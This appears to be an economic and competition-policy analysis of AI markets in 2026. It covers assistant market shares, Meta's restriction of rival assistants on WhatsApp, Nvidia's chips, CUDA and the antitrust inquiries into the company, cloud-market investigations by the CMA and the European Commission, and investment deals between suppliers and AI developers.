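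These are shares of users, which Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) defines as the unique users of a brand across its app and websites. Sensor Tower removes duplicates within a brand, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini presumably counts once for each. The measure excludes revenue and businesses that reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Ranking by revenue could give a different order, since Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) found that the leading assistants' shares of daily users diverged from their revenue per user.

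Other measures of use give a similar total but a different third company. Sensor Tower (2026) also measured the time people spent in assistant apps, and Fortune (2026) reported app shares from another data company, Apptopia.

| Measure | Three largest assistants | Combined share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique users, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | 84.4% |
| Time spent in apps, early 2026 (Sensor Tower) | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini | Nearly 90% |
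| App market share, early 2026 (Apptopia) | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok | 85.7% |

The market is concentrated by any of these measures, but companies can still rise quickly in it. Grok, xAI's assistant, rose from 1.6 to 15.2 percent in a year, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT's share of users fell from 65.3 percent in December 2024 to 46.4 percent in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower data in Digital Applied (2026).

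Concentration has fallen but remains high on a standard index that adds up the squares of all the shares. ChatGPT alone contributed about 4,260 points in December 2024. By May 2026 the three leaders together contributed about 3,030, still far above the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

The shares also give a rough idea of who might gain from foreclosure. If ChatGPT disappeared and its users moved to other assistants in proportion to those assistants' current shares, Gemini would receive about 52 percent of them, and no company outside the top three would receive more than about 19 percent. Under the same assumption, Gemini would receive about 31 percent of Claude's users if Claude disappeared.

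With the invented threshold of 40 percent, Google would gain by refusing to supply OpenAI but not by refusing to supply Anthropic. A cloud company with a little-used assistant would lose by refusing either. The real margins could reverse any of these results, and both developers have other suppliers. But the comparison suggests that authorities should worry most about suppliers whose own AI products are already popular.

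The 84 percent figure doesn't directly measure who controls the inputs. Two of the three leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, together have about 57 percent of users, and both buy much of their computing power from companies that compete with them. The Autorité de la concurrence acknowledged that they became important without controlling every stage of production. This is fairly strong evidence that suppliers have not generally refused to supply rivals. It's weaker evidence about how suppliers treat smaller developers, which can't offer a cloud company billions in sales.

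### Entry through other companies' models

A company can now launch an AI agent without training a model. It can pay for a model through an API or use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to run. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers more than 100 models and Google's Model Garden more than 200, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The authority concluded that it is easier to start offering agents than models. Amazon and Apple use other companies' models in their assistants, although they could presumably afford to train their own.

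The authority's June 2026 survey of five cloud services shows how the two routes differ. Four open-weight model families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, were available on all five. Google's Gemini 3 and Amazon's Nova were each available only on their developer's own service. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was on the three large American services but not on the French services Scaleway and OVH. A company that offers a model only on its own cloud is practicing a form of withholding, but this has little effect on rivals while good substitutes are available elsewhere.

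Customers who use a model through an API depend on its owner, who controls updates and outages, can raise the price, and may forbid them to use the model's output to develop a competing model. An agent supplier can reduce this dependence by using several models. An open-weight model reduces it further because the supplier can keep running its own copy. The best open-weight models came close to the leading proprietary ones in the rankings the authority consulted in July 2026, but the authority still doubted that an open model would always be enough to keep a supplier competitive in the long term.

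Open weights also don't remove the need for computing power. A company that downloads a model still has to run it, and needs more computing power as its agent becomes more successful. The authority therefore judged that growing in the market is harder than entering it. It also found that large companies have an advantage in reaching users, because they can build an assistant into a phone or office program people already have. Many people use several assistants, which makes it easier for a newcomer to find its first customers, but people may lose their saved history if they switch completely.

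In the authority's view, the consultation responses also confirmed that model developers still face the barriers it found in 2024, namely the need for computing power, data and expertise. The growing number of agents is therefore good evidence of competition among products built on models, but much weaker evidence of competition among the companies that train the best models.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

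The price of using AI has been falling, whereas one might expect suppliers with lasting market power to raise prices or at least keep them high. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, cited an economist's warning that cheaper tokens, the small pieces of text by which suppliers charge, are leading companies to spend even more on AI.

Falling token prices are evidence against the view that a few suppliers can charge what they like, but they aren't conclusive, because costs have also been falling and more competition might have lowered prices further. The number of tokens per task has also grown. Agents work in many steps and can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary task, according to research cited by the Autorité de la concurrence. Another study put the cost of a single answer at 4 cents in 2023 and of a complex task run by an agent at $1.20 in 2026.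 The agent does far more work, so this isn't a thirtyfold price increase, but a company that supplies agents still has to pay the larger bill.

A cloud company could have less reason to refuse a rival that uses more computing. In the invented example, a rival that needed three units per user instead of one would bring the company a profit of 60 for each user the rival served. If the company still earned only 50 on a user it won, refusal could never be profitable while it had spare capacity. In a shortage, though, the company could sell those units to someone else, and the rival's need for three times as much computing would make it more vulnerable.

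### A refusal of access at WhatsApp

The clearest case of a company shutting out rival AI developers concerns access to users, which is not one of the four inputs the G7 ministers named. Meta owns the messaging service WhatsApp and has its own assistant, Meta AI. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. Ribera (2026) recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that, until January 2026, people could also use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through WhatsApp. Meta readmitted rival assistants in March 2026 for a fee.

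On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. The Commission considered the fee equivalent in practice to a ban. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes WhatsApp as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". That wording fits the Android Auto judgment, under which the Commission would not have to prove that WhatsApp is indispensable.

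Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first argument has some force for the largest rival, ChatGPT, whose app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, four months after the ban took effect. It has much less force for a small assistant like Luzia, which can't count on people seeking it out. Whether access is a key input can therefore depend on the competitor.

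*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta also objected that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, replied that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Her reply supports a lower fee more clearly than free access for everyone. But setting a fair fee could have taken months, and the Commission feared that small rivals would leave the market in the meantime. The Commission has so far found an infringement only "at first sight", which is enough for a temporary order but not for a final decision against Meta.

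## AI chips and the software that runs on them

AI assistants need chips to run. Nvidia, an American company that started out making graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. GPUs do many simple calculations at the same time, which suits the huge multiplications inside an AI model. Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips, so those companies also have some control over the supply.

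### From a design to a working data centre

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design AI chips for sale to other companies. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium, but install most of them in their own data centres and rent out the computing power. Large companies that want their own chip often hire Broadcom or Marvell to turn their plans into a finished design.

A contract manufacturer, or foundry, then makes the chip. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, AMD's, Google's and Amazon's. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories but far fewer AI orders. Moving a chip to another foundry means adapting the design to a different manufacturing process, which can take a year or more. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit.

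Memory speed matters because a processor has to read a model's parameters each time it produces a token. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the processor can read them 80 times a second. A user then gets at most about 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor calculates. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips beside the processor. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities.

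The largest models run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a data centre also needs fast links and switches. Nvidia and Broadcom are the main suppliers. Developers need software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, that translates their programs into instructions for a particular chip.

| Step | Serious suppliers in late 2026 | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Two that sell widely, two that mostly rent out | Nvidia and AMD; Google and Amazon |
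| Manufacture | One leader, two challengers | TSMC; Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Networking | Two leaders, several smaller | Nvidia and Broadcom; Marvell, Cisco and others |
| Software | One leader, three challengers | Nvidia (CUDA); AMD, Google and Amazon |

The counts depend partly on judgement about which companies could fill a large developer's order, and they leave out Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Based on these counts, a new chip designer would probably do little to relieve a shortage while TSMC and the memory makers have no spare capacity, because it would need the same factories as Nvidia.

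### Nvidia's revenue and its market share

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Its data centre business brought in $107.6 billion, or about 93 percent of the total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 percent, so customers paid about four times what the products cost Nvidia. Research spending explains little of that gap, because operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion. Operating profit was $77.5 billion.

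Nvidia's market share can fall while its revenue grows, for example if its sales double while the market triples. Its share also depends on whether the market includes chips that companies make for themselves. Suppose that in one year Nvidia sells 80 units of computing power, AMD sells 10 and Google builds 30 for its own data centres. Nvidia then has 89 percent of the computing power sold but 67 percent of the new capacity. The 67 percent figure is more relevant to a developer that can rent Google's chips, and the 89 percent figure to a cloud company that has to buy chips. Published estimates of Nvidia's share of data centre GPU sales have usually been above 80 percent, but they leave out Google's and Amazon's chips because those aren't GPUs.

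Several of Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips, and Nvidia's sales offer weak evidence that those chips are replacing some of its own. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, up 195 percent in a year. The growth rates imply that sales to the largest customers rose by only about 71 percent, but this may be because the smaller clouds were expanding faster.

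### Why developers stay with CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, long before most companies had any use for AI chips. Most AI developers today write in a framework such as PyTorch and never write CUDA code themselves. The framework calls libraries of ready-made routines, which Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning to the company's chips.

A developer who moves from Nvidia's chips to another company's can often keep most of a PyTorch program. But engineers have to rewrite any custom routines, find out why some operations run slowly, and check that the model still behaves the same way. Nvidia's licence terms also restrict the shortcut of translating compiled CUDA programs to run on other chips.

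In a hypothetical case, switching away from CUDA costs a developer $50 million in engineering time, and a rival's chips are 15 percent cheaper for the same work. A developer that spends $1 billion on chips would save $150 million, so it switches. One that spends $100 million would save only $15 million, so it stays unless the rival's chips are more than 50 percent cheaper. The break-even budget is about $333 million. Small customers can therefore remain tied to CUDA long after the largest ones have found alternatives.

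The Autorité warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in its 2024 study of generative AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). That dependence has probably weakened since. AMD and Google both adapt PyTorch to their own chips, and every customer benefits from that work. AI systems that write code should also make switching cheaper. CUDA's advantage is likely to last longest in unusual research, where developers write many of their own routines.

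### Bundles and the queue for chips

Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells complete racks as well as chips. Its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, connects 72 GPUs through Nvidia's own links. Customers benefit when a single company makes all the parts work together, but bundling can also exclude an equally efficient networking rival.

Suppose Nvidia charges 1,000 for a set of chips and 200 for the networking equipment, but 1,050 for both. A customer that buys a rival's networking equipment still pays 1,000 for the chips, so the rival can charge no more than 50 if it is to match Nvidia's price for both. If the equipment costs 100 to make, an equally efficient rival loses money on every sale. The European Commission's 2009 guidance on exclusionary abuses uses a similar comparison, as do some US courts. An authority would need the prices in Nvidia's contracts to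 apply it to the company. It would also have to consider technical ties, because Nvidia could favour its own networking equipment without a discount by making its chips work less well with rivals' equipment.

In a shortage, Nvidia also decides who gets chips first. A cloud company that has ordered 10,000 Nvidia chips and is thinking of buying 1,000 from AMD might worry that Nvidia would respond by delivering three months late. If each chip rents for $3 an hour around the clock, the company would lose about $6,500 in rent per chip, or $65 million in total. To offset this, AMD would have to cut the price of each of its chips by $65,000, which may be more than the full price. The real loss would be smaller, since the late chips would still earn rent after they arrived. But fear of a delay may be enough to stop the company from buying AMD's chips, even if Nvidia has never threatened or delayed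 anyone.

Nvidia also has a strong claim on factory capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest results, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the products it sold in the October quarter, so the commitments would last more than three years at that pace, or less if sales keep growing. Such large orders may encourage TSMC and the memory makers to build new factories, which would eventually help Nvidia's rivals too. But the orders may also leave rivals waiting for capacity. An authority could find out which effect is stronger by asking the suppliers how much capacity they have added because of Nvidia's orders and how much remains for others.

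### The French and American investigations

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on Nvidia. On 9 July 2026, Umberto Berkani, who heads the Autorité's investigation services, told reporters that his team was "nearing the end of the investigation", according to Stanciuc. He gave no date for a decision, and the case was still open in late October.

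The Autorité has not made its allegations public. Its 2024 market study listed possible abuses by chip suppliers, including price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers, but these are not charges against Nvidia. The investigation may also end without a penalty. Investigators must send Nvidia formal objections and let it respond before the Autorité's board can find an infringement. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a group's annual worldwide turnover, which for Nvidia would be more than $20 billion, since its revenue was $212 billion in its last two quarters alone. Fines are usually far below the maximum.

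The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it put pressure on buyers, which would fit the concern about who gets chips first. In November, Seyfferth (2026) relayed in *Semafor* a report of three legal proceedings that might affect Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation. The department has not gone to court to accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, and the length of the inquiry is little guide to the strength of its evidence.

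The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia designed a licensing deal with the chip company Groq to avoid merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

The legal risk may already have changed Nvidia's behaviour. In summer 2026 it began financing smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, in return for a share of their revenue. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that the arrangements could expose it to an antitrust suit. By then Nvidia had suspended them, less than two months after launch, according to The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026). Such financing can help new cloud companies enter the market, but it can also make them reluctant to buy from AMD.

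### Run:ai, Arm and Hugging Face

Run:ai, an Israeli company, makes software that divides a pool of GPUs among many users so fewer sit idle. According to EU Reporter, its revenue was negligible when Nvidia agreed to buy it. The deal fell below both the EU's and Italy's merger thresholds, but Italy's competition authority used a power to "call in" smaller deals and referred the case to the European Commission, which accepted it on 31 October 2024. This was the first such referral the Commission accepted after the EU's highest court restricted the practice in September 2024, according to *Catch me if you can*, a commentary by the law firm Weil. Italy could still refer the deal because its call-in power allowed it to review the deal itself.

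The Commission considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data centre GPUs. Nvidia could have harmed competition by making its GPUs work less well with software that competes with Run:ai's. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024, finding that customers would still have good alternatives that worked with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia nevertheless asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept the referral, arguing that the Commission had misread the merger regulation and breached the earlier judgment, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The dispute is mainly about the Commission's power to review small AI deals.

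The clearance shows only that the Commission didn't expect this purchase to make competition worse. It doesn't resolve the French and American questions about how Nvidia treats its customers. Nvidia's 2020 agreement to buy Arm, a British company whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals license, met much more resistance. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to weaken those rivals, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

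In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Hugging Face also sells AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*. Stan, citing a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, writes that the Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over one of the main ways AI models reach developers, and so a means of harming rivals.

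As with Arm, other chip companies rely on Hugging Face, the business Nvidia wants to buy. AMD, Google and Amazon all want the popular models there to run well on their chips, and Nvidia could delay the work needed for that. As with Run:ai, there may be alternatives, because much of Hugging Face's software is open source and others can host the same models. But developers use Hugging Face because other developers do, and a rival would find it harder to attract them than to copy the code. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

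### Rival chips and large customers

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a company can build a leading model without Nvidia's chips. Anthropic uses both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for access to up to one million TPUs. That month OpenAI agreed to use AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power, and to develop its own chip with Broadcom. These deals are strong evidence that the largest developers have alternatives to Nvidia. They also suggest that winning such customers is expensive, since AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares.

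Nvidia's high margins give large customers a good reason to design their own chips. A cloud company that spends $10 billion a year with Nvidia pays about $7.5 billion more than the products cost Nvidia to make. Even if the company designs a worse chip and saves only a third of its bill, it saves $3.3 billion a year, enough to repay a $2 billion design programme within months of the chips entering service. The same programme would make no sense for a start-up that spends $50 million on chips. The start-up benefits only if it can rent the new chips or if Nvidia lowers its prices in response.

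Nvidia's defenders can also argue that its margins are a fair reward. Nvidia funded CUDA for years when there was little demand for it, and companies would take fewer such risks if authorities cut their profits whenever one succeeded. This is a good argument against regulating Nvidia's prices, but it doesn't justify pressuring customers to avoid AMD, because that would protect Nvidia's profits without improving its products.

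New entrants can also respond only slowly to high margins. Designing a chip typically takes two or three years, and entrants then have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity at TSMC and for HBM. Entry can therefore be profitable and still add little supply for several years.

### Telling lasting market power from a shortage

A shortage and lasting market power both produce high prices and long waits, so neither shows which of the two is at work. Other evidence would be more useful:

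| Evidence | If the problem is a temporary shortage | If Nvidia has lasting market power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival chips | They sell out too, at high prices | They are available and cheaper for the same work, but customers stay with Nvidia |
| Prices after waiting times shorten | They fall | They stay high |
| Order of deliveries | It follows order dates and customers' readiness | It favours customers that avoid rivals |
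| Cost of switching chips | It is low for ordinary models | It is high even for ordinary models |

The delivery records would be especially informative because an authority can demand them before the shortage ends. It could compare customers that placed similar orders on similar dates and check whether those that also bought from AMD waited longer.

Nvidia's published margins are less useful. Its gross margin was about 65 percent in the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the AI chip boom, and is now about 75 percent. If costs stayed the same, a return to 65 percent would mean prices about 28 percent lower. That is a rough estimate of how much the boom may have added to prices, although Nvidia now sells a different mix of products. Over the past year the margin barely moved while revenue doubled, which could mean that demand kept pace with supply or that Nvidia had little need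 to cut prices.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would rise by only about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent in the quarter before. A fall in the margin would be good evidence against lasting market power if it happened because customers were using rival chips to bargain for lower prices. More expensive memory could also reduce the margin, but that would show only that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were getting a larger share of the profit.

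## Cloud computing and the investments tied to it

Most AI developers rent computing power from a cloud company instead of buying Nvidia chips themselves. The cloud company buys the chips, builds the data centre and charges customers for the time they use. The largest cloud companies are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips.

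Renting suits a company that needs a lot of computing for a short time. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips might cost $400 million to install and last five years. Owning it would cost $80 million a year, plus perhaps $20 million for electricity and staff. At $3 per chip per hour, a developer could rent the cluster for a 90-day training run for about $65 million, while a full year would cost about $263 million. Owning would be cheaper if the developer used the chips for more than about 38 percent of the year.

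The leading developers keep their chips busy all year, so on these numbers they should own them. They still rent much of their computing because owning would mean paying the $400 million upfront and waiting years for a data centre. Some have begun to build their own. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States with the cloud company Fluidstack.

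### What it costs to leave a cloud

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free and charge an egress fee for each gigabyte that goes out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving five million gigabytes costs $250,000, a small expense for a developer that spends $65 million on a training run. The fee matters more to a company that stores a lot of data and does little computing, or to one that uses two clouds at once and pays every time data passes between them.

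Software is a bigger obstacle for most AI developers. Each cloud has its own databases, security settings and tools for managing logins, so engineers often have to rewrite a program before it runs well elsewhere. Many engineers also know only one cloud. A developer that has tuned its code for Google's or Amazon's own chips has even fewer alternatives, since few other clouds offer those chips.

Discounts can also tie a customer to its provider. In a committed-spend agreement, the customer promises to spend a minimum amount in return for lower prices. For example, a customer might need $100 million of computing a year and have committed to spend $80 million with its current provider. A rival could compete for $20 million of that work by matching the current price. To compete for $30 million of it, the rival would have to charge no more than $20 million, because the customer would still owe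 its current provider $80 million for the remaining $70 million of computing.

The UK CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that these agreements were widespread but did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could still compete against them profitably. This may be partly because UK cloud spending has risen by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. At that rate, a commitment that covers all of a typical customer's needs this year covers only about 77 percent of them next year.

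### Market shares and what they measure

The most widely quoted cloud market shares come from Synergy Research Group, a market research company that measures what businesses worldwide spend on cloud infrastructure. Its figures exclude computing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google use for their own products. The CMA measured only the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and separated raw computing, storage and networking from the platforms on which customers build applications.

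| Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure, world, last quarter of 2025 (Synergy) | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Raw computing, storage and networking, UK and EEA, 2024 (CMA) | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platforms for applications, UK and EEA, 2024 (CMA) | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

The world figures are from Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon's share fell by two points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Google's rose by two. It puts the three companies' combined share at 67 percent, against 63 percent in the table. The higher figure may reflect a narrower definition of the market, because the combined share had risen only from 61 to 63 percent in the two years to late 2025, while quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to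 $107 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

None of these figures covers AI chip rental separately. CoreWeave takes in more than $1.5 billion a quarter, a little over 1 percent of the world total, yet it is an important supplier to OpenAI and other large developers. The market shares are therefore better evidence about ordinary business computing than about the choices open to an AI developer.

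### The UK investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. In a market investigation, the CMA asks whether features of a market harm competition, without accusing any company of breaking the law. A group of four led the inquiry, which finished on 31 July 2025 after an extension, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*.

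The group looked at the providers' market shares, capacity and new customers to judge whether the leaders' positions would last. It compared their profits with their cost of capital and examined how often customers switched and what stopped others from switching. It concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years.

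Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. This is weak evidence on its own, because satisfied customers also stay, but the high returns and the obstacles that customers described strengthen it. The CMA calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent above those in a well-functioning market. The calculation was illustrative, and the CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge.

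The CMA also examined Microsoft's software licences. AWS and Google pay Microsoft for programs such as Windows Server, which their customers run in the cloud. For some programs, Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more than it charges some of its own cloud customers for the finished product. Customers used certain Microsoft programs far more on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, than on the other two, and the CMA attributed at least part of the difference to the licences. This is a documented case of a supplier weakening its rivals through price and terms instead of refusing to supply them.

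The CMA thought AI had not yet changed competition between cloud providers much. Only a small number of customers, mostly model developers, rented large amounts of AI computing. AI features had a limited influence on which provider other customers chose, though the CMA expected that influence to grow.

The group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow the authority to impose tailored duties on them. In March 2026, the board decided not to open those investigations for now. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies offered instead:

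- They would waive egress fees for customers that leave, even if they leave only one service, and give them at least 180 days to move.
- They would lower the fees for customers that use several clouds at once.
- They would connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, so it chose to investigate the company's business software. In October 2026, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft in that area. It has to decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

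The CMA also reviewed the cloud commitments in October. Both companies had dropped fees for departing customers and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another. A full cloud investigation remains possible, according to *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (Reuters, 2026). The CMA then asked developers for evidence on both problems by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

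Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, argued that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Boost competes with Microsoft and Amazon, but the doubt is reasonable, since the two companies have moved fastest on fees and the technical obstacles are harder to remove. A clear rise in the 1 percent switching rate would be good evidence against Boost's view, though not conclusive, because AI coding agents should also make it cheaper to rewrite software for another cloud.

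### The European Commission's designation

On 8 December 2026, four days after the Paris summit, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. They are the first cloud services subject to the law's binding rules.

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains why this took so long. A service normally qualifies for DMA oversight if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner has either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses under contract, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, a hospital that runs an app on Azure is one customer, no matter how many patients use the app.

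The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of these numbers, after investigating how important the service is and how lasting its position is. It opened one investigation each into Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the main reasons: AWS and Azure are the largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technology that makes it hard for businesses to leave.

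The European Commission gave AI more weight than the CMA had. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (June 2026), the Commission called Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that they played a limited role. Both could be right, because businesses adopted AI quickly in between, but the Commission's announcement contains no data to settle the matter. In December, the Commission said more cautiously that investment in AI services reinforced the existing dependence.

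Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover if they don't. Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly apply to the cloud. The companies must let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, and let them transfer their data continuously and in real time. Neither duty would help an AI developer get chips sooner. The legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud services in mind, and a third investigation, into whether the law suits the sector, is still open.

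*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to appeal and that Microsoft objected to the Commission leaving out Google. Microsoft's objection has some merit worldwide, where Google's market share is two thirds of Azure's and Google is growing. It has less merit in Europe, where the CMA found Google far behind in 2024. An appeal to the EU courts does not normally suspend gatekeeper duties.

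Another G7 authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, is examining whether Microsoft makes it harder to combine Azure with other providers' services, according to the CMA.

### Following the money through one deal

Cloud and chip companies also invest in the AI developers that buy from them. The supplier provides cash, or sometimes computing credits, in exchange for shares, and the developer promises to buy the supplier's products. Critics call this circular financing because some of the investment comes back to the investor as revenue.

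Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025 and published its main figures. The money moves as follows:

1. Nvidia invests up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Both receive a stake in the company.
2. Anthropic commits to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.
3. Microsoft supplies that computing with Nvidia's systems, which it has to buy from Nvidia.
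4. Nvidia records those purchases as revenue.
5. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, partly through Microsoft's cloud, and uses the income to help pay its Azure bill.

Even if Nvidia and Microsoft invest the full $15 billion, Anthropic needs at least another $15 billion from customers or other investors to pay for the $30 billion of computing. Nvidia could still recover its investment quickly. If Microsoft spent half of the $30 billion on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would make a gross profit of about $11 billion at its current margin, and it would still own its shares in Anthropic. The companies have not published how much of the money Microsoft will spend on Nvidia's products.

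Anthropic receives a hidden discount if Nvidia pays more for Anthropic's shares than they are worth. If Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares that other investors would buy for the same amount, it is making an investment, and its chip sales are as real as any others. If the shares are worth only $7 billion, Nvidia is in effect refunding $3 billion of the price of its chips, and its revenue overstates what the buyer was willing to pay.

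Such deals can affect competition even when the supplier pays a fair price for its shares. A chip designer with an equally good product but less cash may lose the order because it can't also invest in the customer. The suppliers take a risk too, because if demand for AI falls, their sales and the value of their shares in customers both fall.

### The FTC staff report and what changed afterwards

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of an offence. Its staff published a report on 17 January 2025 covering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

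The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers and rights to some of their revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, exercise some control or be an exclusive partner. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The partners also exchanged technical and commercial information that other companies could not get.

The staff identified several possible harms from these terms. The partnerships could leave other developers with less access to computing and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change clouds, and give the investors sensitive information about companies they compete with. The staff's account of the terms is strong evidence because they could demand confidential documents. Their discussion of harm is more tentative because they did not measure any effect on prices or rivals. All five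 commissioners voted to let the staff publish, but Andrew Ferguson, now the chair, dissented in part.

Four days after the report, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, as part of OpenAI's reorganisation as a for-profit company. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent in the new company, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The following week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and in April Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud.

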